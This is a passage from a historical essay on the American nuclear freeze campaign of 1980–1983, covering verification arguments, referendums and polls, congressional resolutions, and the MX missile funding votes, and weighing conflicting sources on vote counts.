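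Factories that assembled warheads were harder to check. The administration maintained that even very intrusive inspection would give little confidence that no new warheads were being made. Some experts who had defended the SALT treaties shared this concern. Paine and Karas thought satellites could verify a ban on warhead production for two or three years, because the Soviet Union would need at least that long to build duplicate plants in secret. They wanted negotiators to use that time to bring all nuclear facilities under international inspection.

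Aircraft, artillery and short-range missiles that could carry either nuclear or ordinary weapons were another difficulty. Paine and Karas thought a full halt to them was politically unachievable for the time being. Their model would have let both countries replace and modernise them as long as their numbers and nuclear payloads did not grow. It was narrower than the freeze voters were about to see on their ballots, although both men were trying to show that a freeze could work.

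In her Scientific American article *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that the halt had to cover testing, production and deployment together because a complete halt would be easier to check, both by inspectors and by satellite. If neither country may build any missiles, a single new one is a violation, and there are no quotas to dispute.

Supporters also argued that small-scale cheating would not matter much. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that 400 one-megaton bombs could devastate either country, and that each side could deliver that many even after a surprise attack. A Soviet planner would also have to consider how the United States would respond if it discovered the cheating. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, thought such a planner would find even a somewhat less than even chance of detection too risky, though American analysts would describe the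 same odds as low confidence. *Freeze verification*, an article on the administration's objections, argued that the risks of cheating were mainly political and smaller than those of continuing to build weapons.

This argument is good on numbers of warheads but weaker on accuracy, and Forsberg's main fear was missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's weapons in their silos. Still, no country could rely on such missiles without flight tests, which the United States could detect. The worst gap in verification was warhead production, where cheating would have gained less. The politics were harder than the technical problem, because a senator who voted for the treaty would have had to tell voters that some Soviet cheating might go undetected.

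### Votes, signatures and endorsements

The campaign began with local votes. In 1980 activists in western Massachusetts collected signatures at supermarkets, then spent the summer and autumn on house meetings, film showings and school talks. On the day the country elected Reagan, the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, by about three votes to two. Sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed similar measures in March 1981. A year later, 159 of Vermont's 180 town meetings did so. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

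Americans across the country voted on the freeze in the autumn of 1982. Wittner calls the vote the largest referendum on a single issue in American history, covering about a third of the electorate. Accounts of the result differ because they count different things.

| Source | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wittner | Nine of ten states | Wisconsin's vote in September and nine statewide votes in November |
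| Wittner | All but three localities | The District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties |
| Time | Eight states | Statewide wins in November only |
| Lowenthal and Freedman; National Academies | 25 of 28 | State and local ballots together, November only |
| Macmillan | 60 per cent in favour | About 18 million votes cast nationwide |

If the 28 ballots include all nine states that voted in November, only 19 were local votes, half as many as Wittner counts. The shorter list must be incomplete or group some places together. By either count, the freeze won about nine in ten contests.

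By November 1983, more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils and at least one chamber in 23 state legislatures had backed the freeze. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, endorsed it even though organised labour had generally been hawkish during the Cold War. Twenty-five national unions, the U.S. Conference of Mayors and all the major religious bodies except the fundamentalist denominations also endorsed it. Early individual endorsers included William Colby, a former CIA director, and George Kennan, an architect of American Cold War policy.

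These endorsements made it hard to call the freeze a fringe cause, but they came mostly from leaders. The Heritage Foundation questioned how well church leaders who condemned nuclear weapons represented American Christians, and the same doubt applies to unions and city councils.

### The rally of 12 June 1982

In the largest demonstration, on 12 June 1982, marchers went from the United Nations to the Great Lawn in New York's Central Park. Established disarmament groups, including Mobilization for Survival and the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, organised it to coincide with a UN special session on disarmament. Religious groups, physicians and scientists supported it, and Bruce Springsteen, Joan Baez and James Taylor performed. The theme, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", combined the freeze with a demand for social spending.

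Macmillan's history puts the crowd at about 750,000, and Wittner puts it at nearly a million. Neither explains how the crowd was counted, but both describe the rally as the largest in the country's history up to that time. At least one later article mistakenly includes the rally in Ground Zero Week, a separate programme of public education about nuclear war held earlier, in April.

Newspapers and broadcasters noticed how ordinary and orderly the crowd was. "It's not just the hippies and crazies anymore," a demonstrator told The New York Times. Much of the crowd still came from existing peace groups, which the organisers had relied on heavily. Even so, a crowd of that size showed commitment in a way a poll could not, because each person had given up a day and some had travelled a long way.

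### How much the support meant

National support for a freeze held steady in 1982 and 1983. In an AP/NBC poll of April 1982, 74 per cent supported a freeze that both sides could verify and 18 per cent opposed it. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 averaged 72 per cent for and 20 per cent against, almost the same as six polls in 1982.

The wording of the questions made it easy to say yes. Californians voted on whether their governor should write to the president and other officials, urging the government to propose that both countries halt "in a way that can be checked and verified by both sides." Voters in Michigan also asked Congress to transfer the savings to civilian use, and those in New Jersey wanted the money to go to "human needs and tax reduction." None of these measures required anyone to give anything up. In Cornwall, Vermont, the freeze came up at the town meeting between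 a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a parking lot, both of which, unlike the freeze, residents would have to pay for.

The Heritage Foundation concluded that many people had used a yes-or-no ballot to express a general hope that the nuclear danger would recede. That is probably true of some, but it does not explain the result in California, where voters heard the opposing case. Administration officials toured the state to speak against the measure, and opponents broadcast an advertisement with the actor Charlton Heston. Californians still approved it by 52 per cent to 48, though support was about 20 points lower than in national polls. California may have differed from the rest of the country, but the gap suggests that some supporters changed their minds once they heard a serious argument against it.

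The California organisers had expected this. Harold Willens, the businessman who paid for much of their campaign, had them add a promise that the United States would verify Soviet compliance. He also removed a passage about spending the savings on social needs, because polls suggested it might lose the measure nearly 10 per cent of voters. The final margin was only four points, so he may have been right. One of their television advertisements, replayed in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, addressed the problem of trusting the Russians by saying that the two countries' leaders should meet and work out how to stop. Voters who accepted this were agreeing only to negotiations, not to a freeze on particular terms.

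Many people supported a freeze only if it would not leave the Soviet Union ahead. In a New York Times/CBS poll, 72 per cent favoured a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed when pollsters asked people to suppose that it would lock in a Soviet advantage. Many Americans probably believed that such an advantage existed. Fiske thought that people saw the Soviet Union as ahead in the arms race, and Reagan had been telling them so. Much of the majority therefore depended on whether the public accepted the campaign's claim of parity, which ordinary voters could not check.

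Many Americans also distrusted the campaign itself. In a poll for Time after the 1982 elections, 39 per cent agreed with Reagan's unsupported claim that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. If 72 per cent supported the freeze at the time, at least one in ten Americans must have both supported it and believed this about its leaders. *Public mood*, a 1984 study of opinion surveys, likewise found that Americans held both negative and positive views of the Soviet Union. Most opposed communism but did not want a more aggressive policy towards Moscow.

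The campaign's leaders worried that their support was "a mile wide and an inch deep." The petition signatures came to about one for every hundred Americans, and the crowd in Central Park, on the lower estimate, to about one in 300. Both numbers are large for a political movement but small next to 72 per cent support. Fiske summed up the typical response to the threat of nuclear war as "Most people do nothing." People expected such a war to kill them, and in one survey they put the chance of one in their lifetimes at about one in three. Yet most said they seldom worried about it, and very few wrote to Congress, gave money or joined a group.

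Fiske did not find this especially strange, because most people do little in politics beyond voting. Activists had only somewhat stronger opinions about nuclear weapons than everyone else. They differed in thinking about nuclear war often, perhaps for several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens could prevent it. Their friends and families also tended to support their activism.

Frightening people more did not turn them into activists. In November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Researchers who studied its audience found that people thought about nuclear war more often for a few weeks and became gloomier about surviving one, but did not change their views on arms control. Some viewers called anti-nuclear groups, mainly to ask for information, but the audience did not flood Congress or the White House with letters.

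## Getting the demand through Congress, 1982 and 1983

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution on 10 March 1982, three months before the Central Park rally and eight months before most of the statewide ballots. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the House version. Members of Congress had to agree on specific wording for the general idea that people had endorsed in petitions and at town meetings, and they argued about almost every part of the text over the next twenty months.

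### Freeze first or reduce first

The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution put the freeze first and reductions second. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, sponsored a rival resolution, which Reagan supported. It reversed the order and called for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels". Lowenthal and Freedman thought the argument had become less about whether to freeze than about when.

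The order mattered because both countries were preparing new weapons. A treaty under Kennedy–Hatfield could have stopped them before they entered service. Jackson–Warner would have let both governments keep building until negotiators agreed on lower, equal totals. That could have taken years, since the SALT II talks had needed almost seven to reach looser limits.

Parity was essential to the case for freezing first. By the autumn of 1983 both camps had put figures into the Congressional Record (1983), the official transcript of debates. Kennedy used a table from a Harvard study group, and Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the freeze, had figures of his own. Kennedy's table lists land, sea and air forces separately, so the bombers can be left out of the count.

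| Measure | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on missiles and bombers (Kennedy) | 9,900 | 7,800 |
| Warheads on missiles only (from Kennedy's table) | 7,150 | 7,500 |
| Warheads on missiles only (Helms) | 7,200 | 7,500 |
| Payload of missiles and bombers, million pounds (Kennedy) | 27.7 | 17.3 |
| Payload of missiles only, million pounds (from Kennedy's table) | 4.2 | 12.2 |
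| Payload of missiles only, million pounds (Helms) | 4 | 11 |

Without the bombers, the American lead in warheads that Kennedy cited becomes a small Soviet lead, and his numbers almost match Helms's. The two senators agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether bombers should count. Bombers take hours to arrive, and Helms pointed out that they would have to get past 10,000 Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. They are therefore less useful for a surprise attack than for retaliation, if they get off the ground in time. Helms worried mainly about what a Soviet first strike could destroy, and Kennedy about whether the United States could still retaliate after one.

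Critics of the freeze called the first danger the "window of vulnerability". In the usual version, as Lowenthal and Freedman describe it, accurate Soviet missiles might destroy most American land-based missiles in one attack, leaving the president with submarine missiles and bombers that were not accurate enough to hit protected military targets. He could then only attack Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union would attack American cities in return. Few people expected this, but some feared that the Soviet government could use the possibility to pressure the United States and its allies.

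Reagan held a press conference on 31 March 1982, partly to defuse support for the freeze, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. He confused matters by saying that the Soviet advantage lay in being able to absorb an American retaliatory strike and then attack again. This differed from the "window of vulnerability" argument, and even some people who accepted that argument criticised his claim. Kennedy replied in the Senate that the United States would still have more than 3,500 warheads after a successful first strike on its land-based missiles.

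Helms had a better argument about the age of the weapons. By his count, 77 per cent of American warheads were at least 15 years old, while 70 per cent of Soviet warheads sat on launchers less than five years old. A freeze that was fair in 1983 might become unfair as the American weapons wore out. Lowenthal and Freedman raised the same concern more cautiously. Kennedy replied by comparing the freeze with Reagan's START proposal. Under START, he said, the Soviet Union could build up to 1,200 new solid-fuel land-based missiles and 3,500 accurate cruise missiles, and under a freeze it could build none. Both men could be right, since a freeze would have stopped new weapons on both sides. But a member who believed that the Soviet Union had just finished its build-up and that the United States had just begun one would still have thought the freeze a bad trade.

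### The summer of 1982

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in late April and early May. On 9 June it voted 12 to 5 for its own text, Senate Joint Resolution 212, which commended Reagan's START proposal, called for sharp reductions to equal levels and asked the United States not to undercut the SALT agreements. The resolution did not mention a freeze. The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution stayed in committee.

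The House Foreign Affairs Committee was more sympathetic. On 23 June it approved House Joint Resolution 521, which urged that the START talks produce a mutual, verifiable freeze, followed by reductions. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* reported that this was the first time any congressional body had approved a freeze over Reagan's opposition, and that seven Republicans voted in favour.

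The newspaper gave the vote as 26 to 9, while Lowenthal and Freedman give 28 to 8. Late votes could explain the two extra members in favour but not the missing opponent, so one of the counts must be wrong. Lowenthal and Freedman's count is more likely to be right, because they wrote for members of Congress, who could correct them, and kept that figure when they updated their briefing in December.

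A week before the House took up the resolution, the Heritage Foundation's *A Freeze Makes No Sense* (1982) conceded that the idea's rhetorical appeal was "almost irresistible". Opponents in the House took the Jackson–Warner approach, keeping the popular word "freeze" but applying it only to strategic forces. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered a substitute text, to which the House added a passage by Benjamin Gilman that made the START talks the highest priority. According to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982), an entry in a database of congressional votes, the amended text urged the Soviet Union to conclude an agreement that "freezes strategic nuclear forces at equal and substantially reduced levels".

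The House adopted the substitute on 5 August by 204 votes to 202. One switch from yes to no would have tied the vote and defeated the substitute. Freeze supporters then tried to send the measure back to committee and lost by 229 to 175. The House passed the amended measure by 273 to 125, so dozens of members who had opposed the substitute must have voted for the final text. Both they and the 204 could tell voters that they had backed arms control.

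A resolution that began as a criticism of Reagan's policy had become an endorsement of it, and he welcomed the vote. In a statement, he said the vote gave strong support to the American negotiators in Geneva, and he thanked Broomfield and two colleagues, one of them the New York Democrat Samuel Stratton (Reagan Library, 1982).

### The constitutional objection

In September 1982, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on separation of powers found Senate Joint Resolution 212 unconstitutional, even though the resolution supported Reagan's own proposal and did not demand a freeze.

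The difficulty was probably the passage on SALT. If Congress had passed a joint resolution directing the United States to respect SALT II's limits, a simple majority in each chamber would have given the treaty some legal effect without the Senate's two-thirds consent. A freeze resolution raised a related problem, because Congress would be telling the president what to negotiate.

Both points had a good answer. Congress funds weapons and can pass laws about the armed forces, and in 1972 it had approved the interim SALT agreement by joint resolution. A resolution that only advised the president also took no power from him. The objection was therefore weak against any measure then before Congress, and would have been serious only if one of them had ordered the president to seek particular terms.

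If the sponsors wrote the freeze as an order to the president, they invited a constitutional fight they might lose, but if they wrote it as advice, members could fairly ask what it was for. The House spent many hours on this question in 1983.

### House Joint Resolution 13

After the August defeat, some of the campaign's allies tried to unseat House members. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report interviewed John Isaacs, a director of Peace PAC, which had chosen a "Doomsday Dozen" of members to defeat, mainly because they had voted against the freeze in August. The group had given their opponents between $500 and $4,000 each. The Democrats gained 26 House seats that November, though a deep recession probably did far more than these small sums to decide the elections.

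Clement Zablocki, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, then brought the freeze back as House Joint Resolution 13. The committee considered it on 17 February and on 2 and 8 March 1983, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Calling for a mutual and verifiable freeze* (1983), and approved it by 27 votes to 9. All but one of the committee's Democrats voted for it, but Republican support fell from seven votes to four. Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended* expected the House to pass it that week but warned that the victory would be "somewhat deceptive", because the text had changed since its defeat in 1982. For example, the resolution's title no longer called for approval of SALT II.

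The House did not pass the resolution that week. In mid-March members rejected two amendments that would have defeated its purpose. One would have let Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating his own reductions, and it lost by only 215 to 209. The other, proposed by Stratton, would have exempted the MX missile, the B-1 bomber and the rest of Reagan's build-up, and it lost by 226 to 195. Markey told Reagan's supporters that if they wanted to build first-strike weapons that was fine, but the sponsors did not. NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported these votes and said that opponents then used further amendments and delays to slow the House until the leadership postponed the final vote.

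The sponsors won by only six votes on the question that separated a freeze from Reagan's policy, even though they had dropped the demand to approve SALT II and the Democrats had many more seats than in August.

Nick Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat, had asked colleagues to pass the committee's version without weakening amendments. He wrote in his newsletter that a freeze meant "halt-stop with no ifs, ands, ors, or buts" (Rahall, in *Weekly Report*). He also described the resolution, much more modestly, as a set of congressional guidelines for the arms talks.

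Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, a report for the magazine Illinois Issues, counted 42 hours of House debate over six days, much of it on whether the resolution would bind the president and his negotiators. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican who led the opposition, accused Zablocki of standing on two stools, one marked "binding" and the other "not binding", while they moved apart. Paul Simon, a freeze supporter also from Illinois, called the resolution "basically a message to the president" and wanted the House to send it and get on with other work.

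Hyde's question was fair. If the resolution was only a message, it could neither bind Reagan, as its critics said it would, nor stop the arms race. Mackay could not see why Democrats pushed so hard for a measure that bound nobody, or why Republicans fought it so fiercely. Both sides probably cared about the vote as a judgment on Reagan. Democrats wanted to use it to reject his view that only an American build-up would make Moscow negotiate, and Republicans wanted to prevent that.

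On 21 April Zablocki moved to limit the debate, and the House agreed by 214 to 194, disposing of about 40 pending amendments to a central part of the resolution. The vote split largely along party lines, although the Speaker, Thomas O'Neill, insisted that the freeze was not a Democratic issue. All 214 votes in favour came from Democrats, and 34 Democrats joined 160 Republicans against, according to the Associated Press report *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (Oregon Daily Emerald, 1983).

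### The Levitas amendment and final passage

The most important amendment came just before the end. Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, proposed that the reductions that were to follow a freeze happen "within a reasonable, specified period of time", which American and Soviet negotiators would set. Both sides in the House understood this to mean that the freeze would end if the reductions did not come in time. The House adopted the amendment by 221 votes to 203.

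Sponsors of the freeze had always wanted reductions to follow it. The Levitas amendment kept that aim but would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow by a deadline. In the original design, the two countries would have stopped building for as long as it took to negotiate cuts. Under the amendment, a government that wanted to resume building had only to hold out until the deadline. The amendment did meet one real objection, that a Soviet Union content with the frozen balance would have no reason to agree to cuts. A deadline would have given it a reason if it feared the weapons the United States would build afterward.

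After winning this change, opponents agreed to a final vote, and the House passed the resolution by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* called it a victory for the movement and a defeat for Reagan, but also "non-binding and largely symbolic", and said he would probably veto it if the Senate approved it. Both sides claimed to have won. Bob Michel, the Republican leader, said that "the pure 'freeze' has lost", while the sponsors said they had kept the central principle.

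Reagan issued a statement the next day (Reagan Library, 1983). He called the Levitas amendment "especially welcome" but said the rest of the resolution was so inconsistent that it was hard to interpret, since it called for both a freeze and keeping an equal balance. He concluded that he could not "responsibly support" it as an answer to arms control.

The sponsors saw no inconsistency, because they believed that the two sides' nuclear forces were already equal. Reagan believed that the United States was behind. The resolution opened by saying that a freeze should be consistent with "maintaining equal overall nuclear capabilities". Freeze supporters took this to describe the situation in 1983, but Reagan could have cited it as a reason to build first and freeze later. The House had voted on the resolution without settling the dispute over parity on which the freeze depended.

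### Which weapon would the resolution have stopped?

Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) summarises the provisions of the House text, which did not become law. In the Senate debate, Helms listed the eight main American nuclear weapons that he thought a freeze would block: the MX missile, the Trident submarine and its new Trident II missile, the B-1B and "Stealth" bombers, the air-launched cruise missile, and the Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles bound for Europe.

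At its core, the resolution called on START negotiators to pursue an immediate freeze, decide "when and how" to achieve it, give special attention to destabilising weapons, arrange verification, and merge the talks on European missiles into START. These provisions did not themselves limit any weapons, because they set aims for talks that Reagan was free to conduct as he liked.

Under the next provisions, until the two governments had ratified an agreement, nothing in the resolution would prevent the United States from modernising and deploying the weapons needed to maintain its deterrent, which included the six strategic weapons on the list. A separate provision covered the two missiles for Europe, stating that without a bilateral agreement the resolution was not intended to stop the United States from carrying out NATO's 1979 decision. The resolution would therefore have stopped none of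 the eight weapons on the day it became law.

Even if Reagan had negotiated a treaty that followed the text exactly, construction of the Trident submarines could have continued, because the resolution excluded submarines from the freeze. It also allowed each side to replace weapons and their delivery vehicles one for one, as long as the replacement was "of the same type". The MX could have replaced an older missile if that phrase meant the same general kind of weapon, such as a land-based missile, but not if it meant the same model, as it did in Forsberg's version of the freeze.

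| Weapon | When the resolution became law | Under a treaty that followed the text |
|---|---|---|
| MX missile | Continues | Stops if "type" means the same model |
| Trident II missile | Continues | Stops if "type" means the same model |
| Trident submarine | Continues | Continues |
| B-1B and Stealth bombers | Continue | Stop if "type" means the same model |
| Air-launched cruise missile | Continues | Stops at the number already in service |
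| Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missile | Continue | Stop at the number already in Europe |

Even this overstates what the treaty would have done. The bombers could carry conventional bombs as well as nuclear ones, and the resolution protected the modernisation of such aircraft for as long as the talks lasted. It also provided that a freeze agreement should not keep the United States from taking measures with strategic systems "to protect U.S. lives". That wording could have covered almost anything, including the missile shield that Reagan had proposed in March. Under the Levitas amendment, work on any weapon that the treaty did stop could have resumed if the cuts were not made on time.

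In a few provisions, Congress gave orders. It directed the president to take steps to ensure that any agreement could be verified, and told certain committees to study further arms control proposals. It also prohibited any action that would "disarm, reduce, or limit" American forces except under a treaty or by legislation. This was the clearest prohibition in the freeze resolution, and it protected the American arsenal. Although the resolution began by endorsing equality, another provision called for a research programme to assure the "superiority" of the American deterrent.

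### What the sponsors gained and gave up

Many of these provisions required the sponsors to give up little in principle. A mutual freeze takes effect only when both sides agree to it, so the resolution could never have stopped American weapons by itself. By saying so, the House answered the charge that the freeze was unilateral disarmament. The clause about NATO addressed the concerns of members who cared about the alliance, and the clause stating that the resolution did not supersede the president's treaty-making powers addressed the constitutional objection.

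The sponsors also gained votes. On 4 May they won 278, 52 more than their highest total in March. Only 203 members had opposed the Levitas amendment, so at least 75 of the 278 had not voted with the sponsors against it. The resolution could have passed without the extra votes, since the sponsors had won every important vote in March and April with between 214 and 226. But they needed the delay to end, and it ended only after they lost on Levitas.

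After losing by two votes in August, the campaign could now tell the public that the House had endorsed its demand almost two to one. But the sponsors had won this majority in a way that made the vote harder to interpret. The 278 members in favor included some who wanted a freeze at once, some who wanted it only with a deadline for cuts, and probably some who thought the measure harmless and wanted to be on the popular side. Nobody could tell from the result how many would support a bill that stopped a particular missile. A member could vote for the freeze on 4 May and for the MX missile later that month without contradicting the resolution.

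The sponsors might have kept a shorter, clearer text and passed it by a few votes, which is how they had defeated the two most damaging amendments in March. A narrow victory would have better shown how many members would stand by the freeze when it became difficult, but it would also have been easier to dismiss. Neither version would have bound Reagan. A large majority for a vague text was a reasonable choice if the aim was to send him a message, but it was poor preparation for a law because it let members avoid the question they would have faced in voting on one.

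### The Senate vote of 31 October 1983

The Senate, where Republicans held the majority, took no vote on the freeze for almost six months after the House acted. Kennedy's resolution reached the Senate calendar, but nobody scheduled a debate on it. He finally offered the freeze as an amendment to a bill raising the limit on government borrowing. He told colleagues he would have preferred a full debate but that this seemed the only way to get a vote that year. Attaching the freeze to a bill the government needed would also have made it harder for Reagan to veto, an advantage Kennedy did not mention.

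Twenty-nine senators sponsored the amendment. Its text was much cleaner than the House version, with no deadline, no exception for submarines and no protection for modernisation. Kennedy and Hatfield included three findings about the danger of nuclear war, then called for a halt, a freeze and finally reductions "through annual percentages or equally effective means". Yet the amendment would have stopped no more weapons than the House text, because it too only stated aims.

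Kennedy made one large concession in his speech, promising that "anything which cannot be verified will not be frozen". Warhead production was the hardest activity to check, so the promise might have excluded it from the freeze.

Helms argued at length against the freeze. He said that the United States had already tried seven nuclear freezes with the Soviet Union, and that the Soviets had broken or ignored every one. But only two of the seven involved commitments by both governments, the 1958 pause in nuclear testing and the 1972 SALT agreement. Four were steps that the United States took alone, such as Jimmy Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber, and one was a Soviet promise about its own missiles. Helms's complaint about SALT was that it had not stopped some Soviet weapons, which was also what Forsberg disliked about it.

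Hatfield replied that the city council of Charlotte, in Helms's home state of North Carolina, had endorsed the freeze unanimously. He also described a morning in June 1980 when a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused a false warning to American commanders that Soviet missiles were on their way from submarines off the coast, and bomber crews started their engines. He admitted that the borrowing bill was "perhaps not the best vehicle" for the subject.

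The government's authority to borrow would run out at midnight, and Robert Dole of Kansas, who was managing the debt ceiling bill, objected that the freeze had "as little to do with the debt ceiling as anything I can think of". Kennedy answered that a freeze would save $100 billion over five years. Dan Quayle of Indiana asked when the vote would come, because it was Halloween and he wanted to take his children trick-or-treating. The leaders agreed on 45 more minutes of debate for the supporters and an hour for the opponents.

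Dole then moved to table the amendment, which would kill it without a direct vote. Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* (1983) records that the Senate agreed, 58 to 40. Some of the 58 may not have objected to a freeze, since senators who voted with Dole could say they were only protecting the borrowing bill. But probably few of them were eager to vote for a freeze, because Kennedy had made clear that there would be no other chance that year.

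Polls taken after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September still found between 77 and 80 per cent of Americans in favour of a freeze, according to the fact sheet that Kennedy put into the record. In March 1982, 34 senators had sponsored the resolution. After a year and a half of rallies, ballots and debate, 40 voted to keep it under consideration. A treaty to carry it out would have needed 67 votes if every senator voted.

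## From a declaration to limits: the votes on weapons money

On 1 November 1983, the day after the Senate set the freeze aside, the House voted on whether to pay for the MX missile. Opponents lost by 208 to 217, so five members could have reversed the result by changing sides. The House had refused to pay for the missile in December 1982 but backed it in May and July 1983. Unlike the freeze resolution, each of these votes decided whether the Pentagon could spend money on a particular weapon.

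### A power that did not depend on Moscow

A freeze treaty needed the agreement of the Soviet government, the president and two thirds of the Senate, but in principle a bare majority in either chamber could stop an American missile by refusing its annual funding. A freeze would have affected at least $14.47 billion, or about 63 per cent, of Reagan's fiscal year 1983 request for strategic forces, and Congress could have cut any of that money without Soviet agreement.

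The same independence was a political weakness, because a vote to cancel the MX stopped an American missile without stopping a Soviet one, and most Americans wanted a freeze only if it covered both countries. Cuts were also hard to keep. Money for the MX came in a bill that paid for much else, and House members who cut it had to defend the cut in negotiations with a Republican Senate. They would then have to win again the next year, when the Pentagon could repeat its request.

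In May 1983, Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, warned colleagues that nobody had ever permanently cancelled a strategic weapon once it had passed the funding stage the MX was then reaching, according to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984).

### The House refuses the money, December 1982

For fiscal 1983 the administration wanted $988 million to start building the MX missile. It planned to put the missiles close together in hardened silos in Wyoming, an arrangement called "dense pack". In theory, the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy those arriving behind them. Joseph Addabbo, a New York Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on defence spending, proposed to remove all the money. Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 751* (1982) records that the House agreed on 7 December by 245 votes to 176.

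The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* printed the result as 276 to 145. That count and the one in the roll-call database both add up to 421 votes, so the newspaper probably miscopied the result, and the database is more reliable. The newspaper also reported that 50 Republicans had voted against the missile and that neither chamber had rejected a nuclear weapon before in memory. The House left research money in place, and most members who opposed production wanted development to continue.

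Support for the freeze partly explains the vote. Geraldine Ferraro, a New York Democrat who had twice supported the MX, switched sides and said she was "very much for the nuclear freeze". But many members were also looking for budget cuts, and few believed in dense pack. The debate fell on the anniversary of Pearl Harbor, and speakers compared the missiles to the American aircraft that Japanese bombers had destroyed as they stood in rows. Jack Edwards of Alabama, the senior Republican on Addabbo's subcommittee, conceded that "dense pack is not flying". A Congressional Research Service brief on the missile noted that the military had been trying for more than a decade to find a basing plan that would survive an attack and that politicians would accept.

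The House's voting record suggests that the freeze was a minor reason for many of the members who voted to cut the MX in December. In August only 202 members of the same House had voted with the freeze's supporters against the rival text, so at least 43 of the 245 who cut the MX had not. The cut also amounted to less than 7 per cent of the spending that a freeze would have affected that year.

Still, the vote had a legal result. Congress bought no MX missiles in fiscal 1983, and the stopgap spending law that Reagan signed on 21 December (Public Law 97-377) restricted part of the development money. According to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 779* (1982), the Pentagon could not begin full-scale development of a basing plan until both chambers had passed a concurrent resolution approving it.

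This concurrent resolution would have legal force because a statute had already made the money depend on it. Voteview describes the measure the Senate passed the following May as approving the use of funds appropriated in Public Law 97-377. Unlike the freeze resolution, the statute set a legal limit, though only a temporary one.

### The House releases the money, May 1983

To find a plan that could pass, Reagan appointed a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general who had been President Ford's national security adviser. Its members and counsellors included two former secretaries of state and four former secretaries of defence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. In April 1983 the commission proposed putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, developing a small missile with a single warhead, and seeking arms control that favoured such missiles.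 The plan gave up one of the MX's main purposes, which was to get American missiles out of vulnerable silos, but it was politically much easier to sell than dense pack.

Democrats Les Aspin of Wisconsin, Norman Dicks of Washington and Albert Gore of Tennessee led a group of moderates who wanted concessions in return for their votes. Press clippings in the Reagan Library's *MX Missiles* (2024) report that they obtained a written promise from Reagan to pursue arms control seriously, and that several senators received a similar letter. On 24 May the House approved the concurrent resolution by 239 votes to 186, with 148 Republicans and 91 Democrats in favour. The Senate approved it by 59 to 39 the next day, allowing the Pentagon to spend several hundred million dollars on engineering and flight tests.

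Twenty days earlier, 278 members of the same House had voted for the freeze. The two majorities total 517 votes in a House of 435 seats, so at least 82 members must have voted for both the freeze and the MX. The exact number is 82 plus the number who supported neither, counting absences and vacant seats as non-support. Most opponents of the freeze favoured the MX, so the true figure is probably not far above 82.

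Those 82 made up nearly three in ten of the members who had voted for the freeze. If 27 of them had voted against the MX resolution, it would have failed.

### How members could support both

The House had written protection for new American weapons into the freeze resolution, so a vote for the MX did not contradict it. There was also a serious argument for supporting both, since developing the MX could help bring about a freeze if the Soviet Union would agree to one only when it had something to fear.

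Aspin and James Wright of Texas, the House Democratic leader, gave more political reasons that had little to do with whether the United States needed the missile. "If we give him this," said Aspin, who had previously opposed the MX, it was up to Reagan to get an agreement, and Democrats could hold him responsible if he failed. Aspin thought killing the missile would lose the party a campaign issue for 1984. Wright feared that a party stand against the MX would look like obstructing the country's defence.

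Other Democrats were angry. Jim Bates, a first-term member from California, collected 112 signatures to force a party meeting on 14 June about why the leadership had sided with Reagan. At a rally outside the Capitol later that day, Senator Kennedy said that any Democrat who thought the party could "purchase peace by voting for MX" should be ashamed.

The bargaining argument depended on Reagan being willing to trade the MX for something the Soviet Union might give up. A week after the party meeting, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee released a letter from Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, saying that the United States would go ahead with the MX unless the Soviet Union gave up its medium and heavy land-based missiles. The Soviet Union had 818 of them, and American negotiators in Geneva were asking it to keep no more than 210. Officials said afterwards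 that Adelman's wording was unfortunate, but confirmed that the United States would demand more than it was asking for in Geneva. One of them said Soviet acceptance was "just not in the cards".

Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, took the letter as proof that the MX was a bargaining chip and that the only question was what it would be traded for. William Cohen, a Maine Republican, called the trade impractical and said he would no longer vote for the missile. Both senators supported a "build-down", under which each side would dismantle two warheads for every new one it built. Eighteen Republican senators had already told Reagan that their votes for flight tests did not mean they agreed to deploy 100 missiles.

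Reagan did change his position somewhat. A letter to Scowcroft that September (Reagan Library, 2024) credited Reagan with "significant changes" to the START proposal. By then Aspin was asking the commission for an approach that would encourage both countries to move away from large missiles with many warheads, a category that included the MX.

### Five votes short, then four

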